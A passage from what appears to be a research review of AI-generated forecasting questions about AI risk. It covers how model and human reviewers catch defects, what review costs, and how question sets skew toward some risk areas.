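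A second check also favored the better models. The researchers gave three other AI forecasters the same news, with and without one of the model-written questions and its answer. Opus's questions improved the forecasters' Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions helped much less, possibly because many of them were about announcements and statements of intent rather than actions.

A question's wording mattered as much as its subject. One market was on whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models wrote questions on whether the police would arrest or charge a suspect, which scored 0.135 bits when the arrests came. DeepSeek-V3.1's question required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market price had moved, so that question scored only 0.002 bits.

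This example also shows a weakness in the method. Someone who learned the answer to DeepSeek's question in advance would have gained nearly as much as from the others, because an arrest usually leads to charges. The market score is higher for questions that resolve when news breaks than for those whose answers become clear gradually. Many questions about AI risk, such as whether alignment research is succeeding, are answered gradually.

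The results apply only loosely to AI risk. Every target was a market that had already resolved, and every model-written question had to resolve within about a month. No comparable market price exists for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. The experiment also had no questions written by people, so it can't show whether an expert would have done better than Opus or no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

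### Do models know what their forecasts depend on?

If a model could identify in advance the facts its forecast depended on, those facts would make good questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 15 Metaculus events and 59 games in an American college basketball tournament. The paper defines a crux as a question on which a model's separate forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

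They first had a model predict the cruxes. They then compared pairs of finished forecasts of the same event, using up to 30 forecasts per event, and extracted the factual questions on which each pair differed. For one basketball game, the model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed on questions such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

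The predicted and actual cruxes overlapped less than two lists made by shuffling them together and dividing them at random. Shuffling shows how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source, so the lower overlap means that the lists were clearly different, not that the model did worse than guessing. Giving the model one finished forecast to read helped, but it still missed many of the cruxes.

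This is a reason to distrust a model's list of "key uncertainties", however sensible it looks, but it doesn't prove that the list is unimportant. The number of turnovers a team forced last week is on record, so forecasts that differ about it may simply contain a mistake. For the Metaculus events, the predicting model also saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. None of the tests was about AI risk, but the method could still be useful there. Someone could have an AI forecaster estimate the same risk 30 times, find where the estimates differ, and turn those differences into forecasting questions.

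### The experiment that would settle it

No published test compares the value of information of model-written questions about AI risk with that of questions from experts and forecasting platforms. The interview study already provides most of the method. A new version could use 120 questions, with 30 each from expert interviews, forecasting platforms, a model with a single prompt, and a full pipeline with verifiers. All four sets would have the same target, such as an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, and the same spread of deadlines.

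The forecasters must not know where a question came from, so one team of editors would put all 120 into the same format without changing their meaning. The editors would also have to remove near-duplicates of the 75 interview questions from the model-written sets. The interview questions have been public since August 2024, so a model might repeat an expert's idea from its training data.

Twenty sceptics and twenty worried experts could each judge 30 of the questions, chosen at random. They would estimate the chance that each question resolves Yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. At 20 minutes per question, this would take each person ten hours and give every question about ten judgements. The organisers should report the two groups separately, since a question can be worth 15% of the maximum to one group and almost nothing to the other. They should also check whether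 the result holds without the most extreme forecaster.

These judgements would still be predictions about how people will change their minds. Someone who expected to go from 2% to 6% after a question resolved Yes might find a reason to stay at 2%. If a third of the questions resolved within a year, the organisers could ask the same forecasters for their new estimates.

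## Can other models catch the defects, and what is left for people?

In most pipelines, one model call checks what another has written. Bosse and colleagues defend this by arguing that, for many tasks, judging a result is much easier than producing a good one. The writer of a forecasting question has to find a subject, a source, a threshold and a wording that all work together. A checker can look at these one at a time, and one serious fault is enough to reject the draft.

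The argument works best for faults a checker can find by reading the draft or following its links, such as a link to an old report. It works less well for omissions. To notice that the criteria don't cover a postponed vote, a checker has to think of the postponement, which the writer failed to do.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of models that judge answers, suggests that stronger models aren't always better judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most capable judge overall, came last at spotting omissions, and GPT-4o-mini, the least capable, tied for first. The exact order means little, because the test had only 50 items for each type of fault and the judges' scores on omissions were within 10 percentage points of each other. But the most capable judge had also done badly on omissions when a different model wrote the flawed answers.

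A checker also needs to see whatever the draft relies on. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge model missed a fault in an answer but flagged it once it could read the three source passages. A model that checks forecasting questions should therefore get the resolution source and today's date along with the draft.

### Shared blind spots

A model that invents a report while writing a question may also treat the report as real when checking the question. Using a checker from another company is one precaution, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this helps much. In that study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but they made mistakes on the same cases 7.7 times as often as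 independent judges would have.

The average correlation between the three model judges' mistakes was 0.56. Applying the formula for the effective number of forecasting questions to the judges gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93% of the time, barely better than one model alone.

Models from different companies shared mistakes about as much as three Gemini models did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models from the same developer share more mistakes, so using models from different companies may still help a little. But it also found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, which makes it harder to find several checkers that are both accurate and independent.

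Weaker models are more independent but less reliable. Hossain and colleagues added five small models, which were right 66% of the time, to a group of six leading ones. This raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 but the majority's accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%. None of these tests used forecasting questions, where models might share more or fewer mistakes.

Shared mistakes in forecasting can also affect the check for trivial questions, because it relies on a quick forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular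 misconception.

More importantly here, Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If the writer and the checker both lean towards Yes, both can rate a question about whether a government will meet its own deadline as uncertain when the answer is almost certainly No.

### When checkers disagree

Letting models discuss their answers can make them less accurate. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three fairly cheap models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. When the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the three alone. Kota attributes this to confident models with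 wrong answers persuading models that had been right.

Disagreement among the models was a more useful signal. On 47% of the questions, all three gave the same answer with high confidence, and they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota would send the remaining questions to people. The vote's overall accuracy implies that it was right on only about 71% of those.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. It was above 92% for sports and finance but below 67% for questions about companies, whatever the method. There were only 50 company questions, but the result is worrying for AI risk, where many questions are about what a few companies do. All three models also used the same search results, so a missing source could mislead them all.

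### Predicting a dispute and judging one

Wen and colleagues' study of Polymarket shows that checking a question before the event is very different from checking it afterwards. Given only a contract's rules and dates, even the best model predicted disputes little better than chance. The researchers then asked five models to decide 259 contracts on which a dispute had already begun. The models could search the web, and each answered three times. The researchers compared the majority answer with the final ruling.

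| Model | Agreed with the final ruling | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These numbers measure agreement with a vote of token holders, who can be wrong. In the market on Zelenskyy's suit, a model that answered No would count as correct, though many traders would object. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before the vote, but a web search can return later pages that report the result. They don't report how often a simple rule, such as always answering No, would have matched the rulings.

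Even so, the models did far better once there was something specific to judge. Reviewing a draft is harder because the event hasn't happened yet. A reviewer could invent outcomes and have several models separately resolve the question for each. If the models give different answers for the same outcome, the wording probably needs work. This would make use of what models seem to do well, but they could all misread a sentence in the same way, and somebody has to think of the awkward outcomes first.

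### One model checks another's science questions

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUSP, a benchmark with one of the better-documented checking processes. GPT-4o wrote questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, about a quarter of them on AI, and from AI leaderboards. Grok-3, a model from a different company, then checked whether each question matched its abstract and was specific enough to verify. Ten people, mostly graduate-level researchers, also judged questions from a random sample of 200 papers and other scientific events.

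| Type of question | Drafts | Kept by Grok-3 | Kept questions that people also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 9,532 | 6,411 (67%) | 93.7% |
| Multiple choice | 4,766 | 4,128 (87%) | 85.8% |
| Open-ended | 4,707 | 4,135 (88%) | 89.5% |
| Date of an event | 4,766 | 2,755 (58%) | 96.8% |

The last column is high, but it covers only questions that Grok-3 kept. It doesn't show how many good questions Grok-3 threw away.

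Half of the yes-or-no drafts asked about a result reported in the abstract, and these were harder to get right when the abstract came from an AI paper. Grok-3 kept 47% of these drafts from AI papers, compared with 63% from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Wu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but AI abstracts may more often claim "state-of-the-art" results without giving a number that somebody could check.

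Grok-3 was sometimes stricter than the human reviewers. One draft asked whether a method would cut the cost of AI reasoning by 30% while losing less than 2% in performance. Grok-3 rejected it because neither number was in the abstract, but a human reviewer had kept it. In another case, Grok-3 was more lenient. It kept a question about scoring above 55.7% on an image-understanding benchmark because the threshold was precise, but a human reviewer had rejected it.

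Neither kind of reviewer was well placed to catch a more basic problem with the other half of the yes-or-no drafts, which were altered versions that should resolve No. For example, a materials paper reported electromagnetic shielding of about 70 decibels at a thickness of one micrometre and about 80 at 1.9. The altered question asked whether any method would reach 75 and 85 decibels by October 2025, and Wu and colleagues recorded the answer as No. But the paper's results alone don't establish that answer, because another laboratory could have reached those levels.

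Grok-3 had instructions to use only the supplied text, and the human reviewers applied the same criteria to the same abstracts. The model and the reviewers could therefore agree on every question and still miss this fault. Human reviewers add little as a second check if they get the same instructions and incomplete evidence as the model.

### Checks that need no model

Ordinary software can find some defects without sharing any of a model's blind spots. It can open every link and flag those that fail or lead to a site's front page. Some websites block automated visits, so a failed link is a reason for someone to check the question rather than delete it.

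Software can also check that the question opens before the period it covers begins, that the period ends before the deadline for sources to report, and that the date in the title matches the one in the criteria. It can check simple arithmetic too. For example, a threshold of 70 aid trucks a day in December has to equal 2,170 for the month, because December has 31 days.

A working link doesn't prove that the page has the right figure, so a person still has to look for the latest value and when the next one is due. For a question about AI, they should also check that the benchmark still accepts new results, or that the company's safety policy still includes the relevant category.

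These checks are worth repeating after the question opens. If a question runs until 2030, a program can easily test its links every month. If a source is about to close, the organiser may still have time to save a copy or announce which fallback applies.

### How people review questions now

Platforms use people before and after a question opens. Metaculus reviews proposed questions and generally rejects those that would take its staff too long to resolve. According to Kota, Kalshi has an operations team that looks up each outcome in a source named in advance, and an Outcome Review Committee that handles ambiguous cases. This gives traders someone to hold responsible, but by then the wording is fixed and their money is at stake.

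Chandak and colleagues published the rules they used to choose the 302 test questions for OpenForesight. After the automatic checks, a reviewer read each remaining question, with its source article available, and rejected it if any of these applied:

- It had more than one correct answer. If an article names several companies that invested in a start-up in July, "Which company invested?" has no single answer.
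- The article reported only a plan. An event scheduled for January 2026 could still move to another venue.
- It was too local or specialised to interest a general audience.
- The answer was already known. "Who stepped down as chief executive in August?" sounds like a forecast, but anyone who knows the company can name its chief executive.

The last rule catches a fault that a search for the answer's exact words would miss. The rule against local subjects makes sense for a general test but could do harm in a set about AI risk, because a failure in one small hospital's AI system might be an early sign of a much wider problem.

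Hillebrandt proposes that a human analyst read the final report on AI risk before publication. The analyst should also read the drafts that the early filters rejected, which the report lists with their quality scores. Models reject most drafts before anyone has written full resolution criteria, so an analyst who saw only the remaining drafts couldn't tell whether the filters had rejected the most important idea.

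The analyst should also look for late changes. In Hillebrandt's pipeline, the revising agent can rewrite a question after the checks for clarity and resolvability, and the new version goes straight to forecasting. If the program posts the question on the prediction site Manifold, a model also shortens the title to at most 120 characters. Either change could introduce a new fault after the checks.

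### Do well-written drafts fool reviewers?

A fluent draft might get an easier review than it deserves. The closest evidence comes from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), in which people rated the explanations that forecasters gave for their predictions. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), but at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast. Length had almost no relation to accuracy.

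The raters also disagreed a lot, with an average agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They were rating explanations rather than draft questions, so the study doesn't show that reviewers accept bad questions because they are long. But it is a good reason not to rely on an overall quality rating. It is safer to ask reviewers what would happen in particular cases, and to hide the verifiers' ratings until they have answered.

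### A workable order of review for AI risk

Skimming the titles can remove drafts that are plainly worthless. It makes sense to check the source and the dates next, since these checks take little effort and a failure can end the review. One person can do them with help from the software. If the source doesn't publish the figure, the question needs a new source before anyone works on its wording.

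Next, two people should read the question separately. Each writes one sentence saying what would make it resolve Yes, then decides how it would resolve under three or four invented outcomes. They compare notes only afterwards, because one confident reader can talk the other out of a correct objection. If they disagree, they should change the wording, not just agree on an interpretation, since forecasters won't have heard their conversation.

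These readers should be people, even if models have already checked the draft. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared how people and five models sorted 2,210 messages into categories. The average overlap between two people's labels was about 0.52, where 1 means identical labels. The overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 between pairs of models, but averaged 0.30 between models and people. This suggests that several models could agree on a reading that most human forecasters wouldn't share, though it doesn't show who was right.

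Models are useful again in the search for edge cases, because they can produce dozens of strange outcomes in a minute and a person can discard the silly ones. Take the earlier question about AI agents that break into an outside organisation's "production systems" and stay for 72 hours. Even after seven repairs, the question still doesn't define "production systems", so two careful readers could disagree about whether it covers agents that spend four days on a test server holding copies of real customer records. It also doesn't say whether a company that the developer partly owns is an outside organisation.

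A subject expert then judges whether the answer would matter. Experts are expensive, and earlier repairs can change what a question asks, so the expert should see the finished wording. The organiser can ask how a Yes and a No would each change the expert's view of the larger risk, which is harder to answer carelessly than "Is this important?" The expert should also see a sample of rejected drafts, because an important idea with a bad source may be worth saving.

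Finally, one editor reads the whole set to check for overlap and for important kinds of risk that are missing. Two good questions may be near-duplicates, or a single court ruling may decide ten questions. Any question rewritten along the way should go back to the source check, because a small change in wording can require a different figure.

### What review costs

Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question by hand, though a few questions took as long as 55 minutes. At the average rate, 100 questions take about 22 hours and 1,499 take about 325 hours, or eight working weeks. All 14,073 of their original drafts would have taken about 3,050 hours, so some automatic filtering was unavoidable.

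Reviewing a draft question may take more or less time than resolving it. The reviewer doesn't have to find the answer, which saves time, but has to consider many possible outcomes instead of the one that happened. The times per question in this table are guesses, meant only to show how the work adds up.

| Step | Who does it | Time per question | Total for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and dates | One reviewer | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
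| Separate readings | Two reviewers | 5 minutes each | 17 hours |
| Edge cases | One reviewer with a model | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Importance | Subject expert | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| The whole set | One editor | n/a | 2 hours |

That comes to about 35 hours, nearly half of it for the separate readings. Having only one person read each question would save about eight hours, but then there would be no disagreements to reveal unclear wording.

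For a large set, the organiser can start with a random sample. If a share d of the questions is defective, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one defect is:

Chance of at least one defect = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With 5% defective and a sample of 59, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Rarer defects need much larger samples.

| Share defective | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Time at 13 minutes each |
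|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 13 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 32 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 65 hours |

Reviewers may miss a defect in the sample. If they catch only 70% of defects, they need to review 85 questions instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding one. The organiser can estimate the catch rate by planting drafts with known defects, and can test the model checkers the same way.

A set can also contain many defects even if a sample from it has none. If reviewers check 59 questions from a set of 1,499 and find no faults, about 5% of the set, or 75 questions, could still be defective. If they do find a fault, fixing that one question won't fix similar ones outside the sample. They should work out what caused it, such as a bad template or a source that has closed, and search the rest of the set for the same problem.

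Random samples work well alongside a check of the riskiest drafts, such as those with difficult wording or no clear source. The organiser should keep the two results separate, because the defect rate among these drafts will be higher than the rate in the whole set.

Sampling saves little time when the set is small. If exactly 5 of 100 questions are defective, a reviewer would need to sample 45 to have a 95% chance of including a defective one, and reviewing the other 55 would take only about 12 more hours. Reviewing all 16 of Hillebrandt's finished questions would take about three and a half hours.

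Reviewing every question is also worthwhile if people will act on individual answers, if money depends on them, or if the questions will stay open for years. For example, a regulator who relies on a single forecast about loss of control has no other forecasts to offset a mistake in the question's wording. Full review is less worthwhile for a training set, because a model can learn from a large set even if some of the questions are bad. At 13 minutes each, OpenForesight's 52,183 training questions would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

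## Do model-written sets skew which AI risks get attention?

A reviewer can approve every question in a set without noticing that none of them covers a serious risk. If people then use the set to decide what to worry about, that risk may get less attention than it deserves. Several published counts show that model-written sets cover some topics much more than others, but almost nobody has tested whether this unevenness changes what people worry about.

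### What the seeds cover

A pipeline will write few questions about AI unless somebody chooses seeds about it. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that news seeds favour current affairs over science and technology. None of their 12 topic groups was about AI, while regulation and policy, the US government, and court cases together made up about 45% of their questions.

The set probably contains some AI questions anyway. A question about an AI law would belong in the regulation group, and 500 of the seeds were about S&P 500 companies, several of which make AI or the chips it runs on. The grouping software also had to sort every question into a fixed number of groups, so it could have spread a few dozen AI questions across several.

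The 330 questions that Goel and colleagues wrote from Al Jazeera articles show a similar pattern. International politics, war and sport account for 74% of them. Technology and AI are in an "Other" category that has only 26 questions and also covers six more topics, including health, religion and business.

Copyright can also affect the mix of sources. Chandak and colleagues used five news outlets, but Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied 77% of the articles. The researchers couldn't use Reuters or the Associated Press because neither outlet lets the archive they relied on copy its pages.

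A pipeline could use only news about AI instead. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) shows what those seeds would contain. It covers 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by English-language outlets in six countries. The articles came through GDELT, which also supplied most of Bosse and colleagues' seeds. GPT-4o sorted the harms into the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) catalogue that combines dozens of published lists of AI risks. One article could count towards several domains.

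| Domain | Lowest share of a country's articles | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 25.1% (Israel) | 44.6% (South Africa) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% (United States) | 38.6% (Australia) |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 15.5% (India) | 25.9% (Israel) |
| Misinformation | 15.4% (Israel) | 21.9% (Australia) |

Human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI and losing control over one's own decisions, got the least coverage, appearing in 9.3% of the articles.

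Within the United States, coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. Misuse of AI appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing ones, while socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of right-wing articles and 36.7% of left-wing ones. Even within the domain of safety failures, left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity. A pipeline that drew on only one of these groups would probably produce different questions.

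Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles on their list because of paywalls and missing pages. Their data also end before the AI break-ins of 2026, which have probably increased coverage of safety failures. But an earlier count also suggests that the most extreme risks are a small part of AI news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) classified 1,060 harms from news coverage, of which 13.2% were economic risks, 3.6% existential risks and 1.6% safety risks.

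Incident reports would give yet another mix of risks. Malicious actors account for the largest share of reported incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident overview*, followed by AI system failures. In the repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, most of the recent malicious cases were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks. Most of the system failures happened because the AI wasn't capable or robust enough for its job.

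The same tracker has never recorded more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in a year, even though American and South African news covered this domain more than any other. A slow change in the job market harms many people without ever being an incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository also classifies only 2% of incidents as happening before a system's release, so seeds from this source would rarely include what companies find in their own tests.

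Research papers can cover dangers that haven't happened yet, but the questions drawn from them depend on which papers someone picks. Hillebrandt chose six sources on cybersecurity, biosecurity, AI governance and the automation of AI research. None was mainly about discrimination, privacy or misinformation, so the model could have written few questions about those risks, however good it was.

### What drafting and filtering favour

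Later steps can make a set less balanced than its seeds.

| Step | Favours | Tends to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting by a model | Familiar institutions and an article's main event | Small details that hint at a new risk |
| Requiring a public source | Laws, court cases, product releases and reported incidents | Harm that companies or governments keep secret |
| Requiring a near deadline | Scheduled votes and launches | Slow harm, such as people gradually losing skills |
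| Moving thresholds towards 50% | Events that could easily go either way | Unprecedented disasters |
| Scoring priority | Sudden events on little-studied topics | Gradual changes and well-studied dangers |

Models tend to converge on the same ideas when drafting questions, as ChatGPT did with its questions about the United Nations. They may also favor the most obvious part of an article. When Chandak and colleagues had a model choose the best of three questions drafted from each article, it picked the first 43.6% of the time. They think the first question is often better. But it is also likely to be about the article's main event, so a passing mention of an AI tool that failed is less likely to become a question.

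The required form of the answer also affects which questions get written. In OpenForesight, almost 45% of the answers are people's names and another 20% are places, and the researchers removed questions with numerical answers. Given an article about an AI safety institute, this pipeline could generate a question about who will run the institute but not about how many models it will test.

Questions written from reported events can also copy too much detail from them. In their 2025 paper on evaluating AI forecasters, Paleka and colleagues cite a question from another team's set about whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. They estimate that over 90% of that set are questions nobody would have asked beforehand, though they call this a subjective judgement. A set built the same way from AI incidents could contain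 many questions about particular scams and few about whether AI scams are becoming more common.

They also point out that a company gets less news coverage after it closes, so sets written from news will contain fewer questions about it. The same could happen to an AI company's safety team after the company disbands it.

Requiring public sources and near deadlines across a whole set of questions excludes particular kinds of risk, even though both rules are sensible for any single question. For example, if people slowly lose the ability to do their jobs without AI, very little of that loss may be measurable by next December.

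Hillebrandt's priority score has a similar effect, because 30 of its 100 points are for outcomes that are soon, sudden or hard to see coming. A harm that is distant, gradual and easy to see coming could get none of those points. It would then need to average about 86 out of 100 on importance, neglectedness and tractability to reach the pass mark of 60.

The table lists the rules' expected effects. None of these research teams ran the same seeds with and without a given step, so nobody knows how large each effect is.

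### Measuring the shift in one pipeline

Hillebrandt gives the number of drafts and finished questions for each source, which allows a rough measurement for AI risk. This table combines the two biosecurity sources that have counts.

| Risk area | Drafts | Share of drafts | Finished questions | Share of finished questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 75 | 61.5% | 3 | 18.8% |
| Biosecurity | 27 | 22.1% | 4 | 25.0% |
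| AI governance | 13 | 10.7% | 7 | 43.8% |
| Automation of AI research | 7 | 5.7% | 2 | 12.5% |
| Total | 122 | 100% | 16 | 100% |

More than half of the governance drafts became finished questions, compared with one in 25 of the cybersecurity drafts. A standard way to summarise such a shift is the total variation distance. If p is an area's share of the drafts and q is its share of the finished questions:

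Total variation distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

The distance is 0 if the two sets have the same shares and 1 if they have no areas in common. Here the shares changed by 42.7, 2.9, 33.1 and 6.8 percentage points. Half the sum is about 43 points, so the distance is 0.43. To restore the original mix, 43% of the questions in the finished set would have to move to a different area.

The pipeline could produce most of this shift toward governance without selecting questions by subject. It filters each source separately and limits how many questions get through, so a source with more drafts can't contribute proportionally more questions. If each of the five sources had supplied the same number of finished questions, the distance would have been 0.41. The fall in cybersecurity's share may therefore have little to do with the subject itself, and it arguably made the set more balanced.

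The limits don't explain why the governance source supplied seven questions when an equal share would have been about three. It could be luck, since one of the five sources would supply seven or more about 13% of the time if every finished question were equally likely to come from any of them. The governance source was a fellowship page, and a page that mentions many research topics might also supply more questions because at most three per topic can advance. The settings may also have differed. By default, five drafts per source pass the quality filter, but 15 cybersecurity drafts passed it, and at least seven governance drafts must have.

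A bigger problem is that at least 178 drafts are unaccounted for, since Hillebrandt gives a total of over 300. If they all came from the unpublished source on laboratory leaks, which supplied no finished questions, about 68% of the drafts were on biosecurity. Biosecurity's share would then have fallen the most, and the distance would be about 0.50. Governance's share rises sharply either way, but these results come from one run of one pipeline on a handful of sources.

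### Human platforms are uneven too

People don't write perfectly balanced question sets either, so it would be unfair to expect them from models. Paleka and colleagues reprint a count of questions in the ForecastBench benchmark by topic and origin. The shares below are for the three largest human platforms in the benchmark.

| Topic | Metaculus | Manifold | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 24% | 18% | 2% |
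| Politics and governance | 18% | 4% | 21% |
| Security and defence | 15% | 2% | 1% |
| Sport | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Other | 17% | 41% | 0.2% |

Many Manifold questions are personal, such as whether the author will go to the gym that day. Across all nine topics in the count, the distance between Metaculus and Polymarket is 0.67. That can't be compared directly with Hillebrandt's 0.43 because the categories differ, but it shows how far apart two sets of human-written questions can be. The counts also cover only the questions that the benchmark took from each platform.

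Researchers can skew a question set without asking people or models for question ideas. Half of the 6,402 questions in the count come from a single database on armed conflict and follow a few fixed templates.

*Curating the Future*, a later version of the work on OpenForesight, gives the narrow range of topics on prediction markets as a reason to write questions from news instead. Alexander points out that questions about a policy's effects attract fewer customers than new kinds of sports betting, so markets also have a commercial reason for their choice of topics. A model-written set doesn't need to attract traders, so its organiser can change the topics without losing money.

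Nobody has published a comparison of the AI risks that model-written and human-written question sets cover. The most useful comparison would pair a model-written set with human questions written for the same readers at about the same time. The 2023 long list is one candidate, but a funder of AI safety research commissioned it, so it probably leans towards that funder's concerns.

### How to audit a question set

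An audit needs a fixed list of risks, and the AI Risk Repository is a good one because nobody designed it around a particular question set. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports that the repository's creators drew on 74 frameworks and fit most of the 1,725 risks they found into 24 subdomains. The repository's seven broader domains are enough for auditing a small question set, while a set of several hundred questions could use all 24 subdomains.

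Two people should label a sample of questions separately, without knowing which ones passed the filters. If a model's labels match theirs often enough, it can label the rest. On the 300 harms that Allaham and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4o had an average F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of the right items a classifier finds with the share of its choices that are correct, and 1 is a perfect score. The lowest score, 0.76, was for human-computer interaction, which was also the domain with the least coverage, so a model could easily miscount the questions that matter most to the audit.

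Some questions fit more than one label. Saeri and colleagues give the example of AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could come under either weapons or dangerous capabilities. The simplest solution is to count such a question as half under each label.

Small sets also look uneven by chance. Suppose a pipeline chooses questions at random and every category is equally likely. The average distance from a perfectly even set would be:

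| Questions in the set | Seven domains | 24 subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

An audit of 16 questions with all 24 subdomains would therefore find a large imbalance even if the pipeline had none.

The hardest part is deciding what the set should look like. Saeri and colleagues' survey offers one possible reference. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the 24 risks over three rounds, with each expert rating the risks they had expertise in. They could read each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. Assuming nobody took extra precautions, their average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for concentration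 of power.

The experts also named their three greatest concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth among their concerns but only 20th by severity. A set with almost no questions about overreliance would match the severity ranking but badly misrepresent the experts' concerns.

Neither ranking shows how many questions a risk needs. A danger with one clear public warning sign might need only two, while another of the same size might need twenty because its signs are spread across companies and countries. The right mix also depends on the readers, since a hospital regulator and a biosecurity funder should want different sets.

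The auditor should publish the reference and the reasons for choosing it before counting any questions. Otherwise, the auditor could too easily pick a reference that makes the set look balanced. Repeating the comparison with a second reference would show how much the result depends on that choice.

The audit should also cover every stage, from the seeds to the finished questions. If no seed mentions a risk, changing the filters won't help. If ten drafts covered the risk but all failed the check for a public source, someone could look for a better source.

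Chen and colleagues do part of this routinely. They tell their question-building agent to try every website on its list, including those that seem unpromising, and to report how its questions are distributed by subject, source and type of answer. The agent must also separately count the sites it read but found unsuitable, those it couldn't open, and those it never tried. An organiser can then tell whether a subject is missing because there was no suitable news or because a website blocked the agent. But without a reference for comparison, the organiser can't tell from the counts whether the mix is good.

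### Quotas and varied seeds

Quotas can set a maximum or minimum number of questions for each kind of risk. Hillebrandt's limit of three questions per topic keeps one topic from dominating the set, but it can't add a missing risk. A minimum would ensure that each risk is included. If a set of 100 questions had to include two for each of the 24 subdomains, 48 places would be reserved and the other 52 could go to the best remaining questions.

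Getting enough drafts for those 48 places shouldn't be hard, since it would take roughly 450 at Bosse and colleagues' rate of about one accepted question in nine drafts. Some subdomains have few good sources, which is a harder problem because a strict minimum would fill their places with bad questions. For example, a model that had to write about AI systems hiding their abilities could write a question about whether a company will admit by June that its system does this. The question would be easy to resolve, but the answer would almost certainly be No, and we would learn little about the systems from it.

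It would be better to leave such places empty and publish a list of them with the reasons. Readers could then see that a risk has no questions because the data are poor, not because somebody judged it unimportant.

A minimum also gives the taxonomy a lot of influence. One of the 24 subdomains is the welfare of AI systems, which Saeri and colleagues left out of their main charts because some of the surveyed experts found it so hard to rate. Reserving as many places for it as for weapons and cyberattacks would need justification.

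Varying the seeds avoids forcing a model to write about a subject it has no material on. An organiser could combine news from several countries and political leanings with incident reports, research papers, court filings and interviews. These sources have different gaps, so they can partly make up for each other. For instance, news covers economic harm heavily, while incident reports cover it poorly. But no mix of public texts will contain much information about a danger that people are keeping secret.

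The two remedies work well together because varied seeds make it more likely that each risk has a decent draft, and a minimum stops the filters from discarding all the drafts on a risk. If the set is for comparing forecasters, the organiser can also average each forecaster's scores within domains before averaging across them, so that a domain with 300 questions doesn't count ten times as much as one with 30. With only three questions in a domain, however, this would give a few lucky guesses too much weight.

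### Does uneven coverage change what people worry about?

The main reason to think they do comes from research on the news. According to agenda-setting theory, the media influence which issues people consider important by choosing which to cover. Allaham and colleagues cite work on this going back to 1972, along with studies in which coverage also influenced public opinion about new technologies. A question set might have the same effect, but far fewer people see one, and its readers are likely to know more about the subject already.

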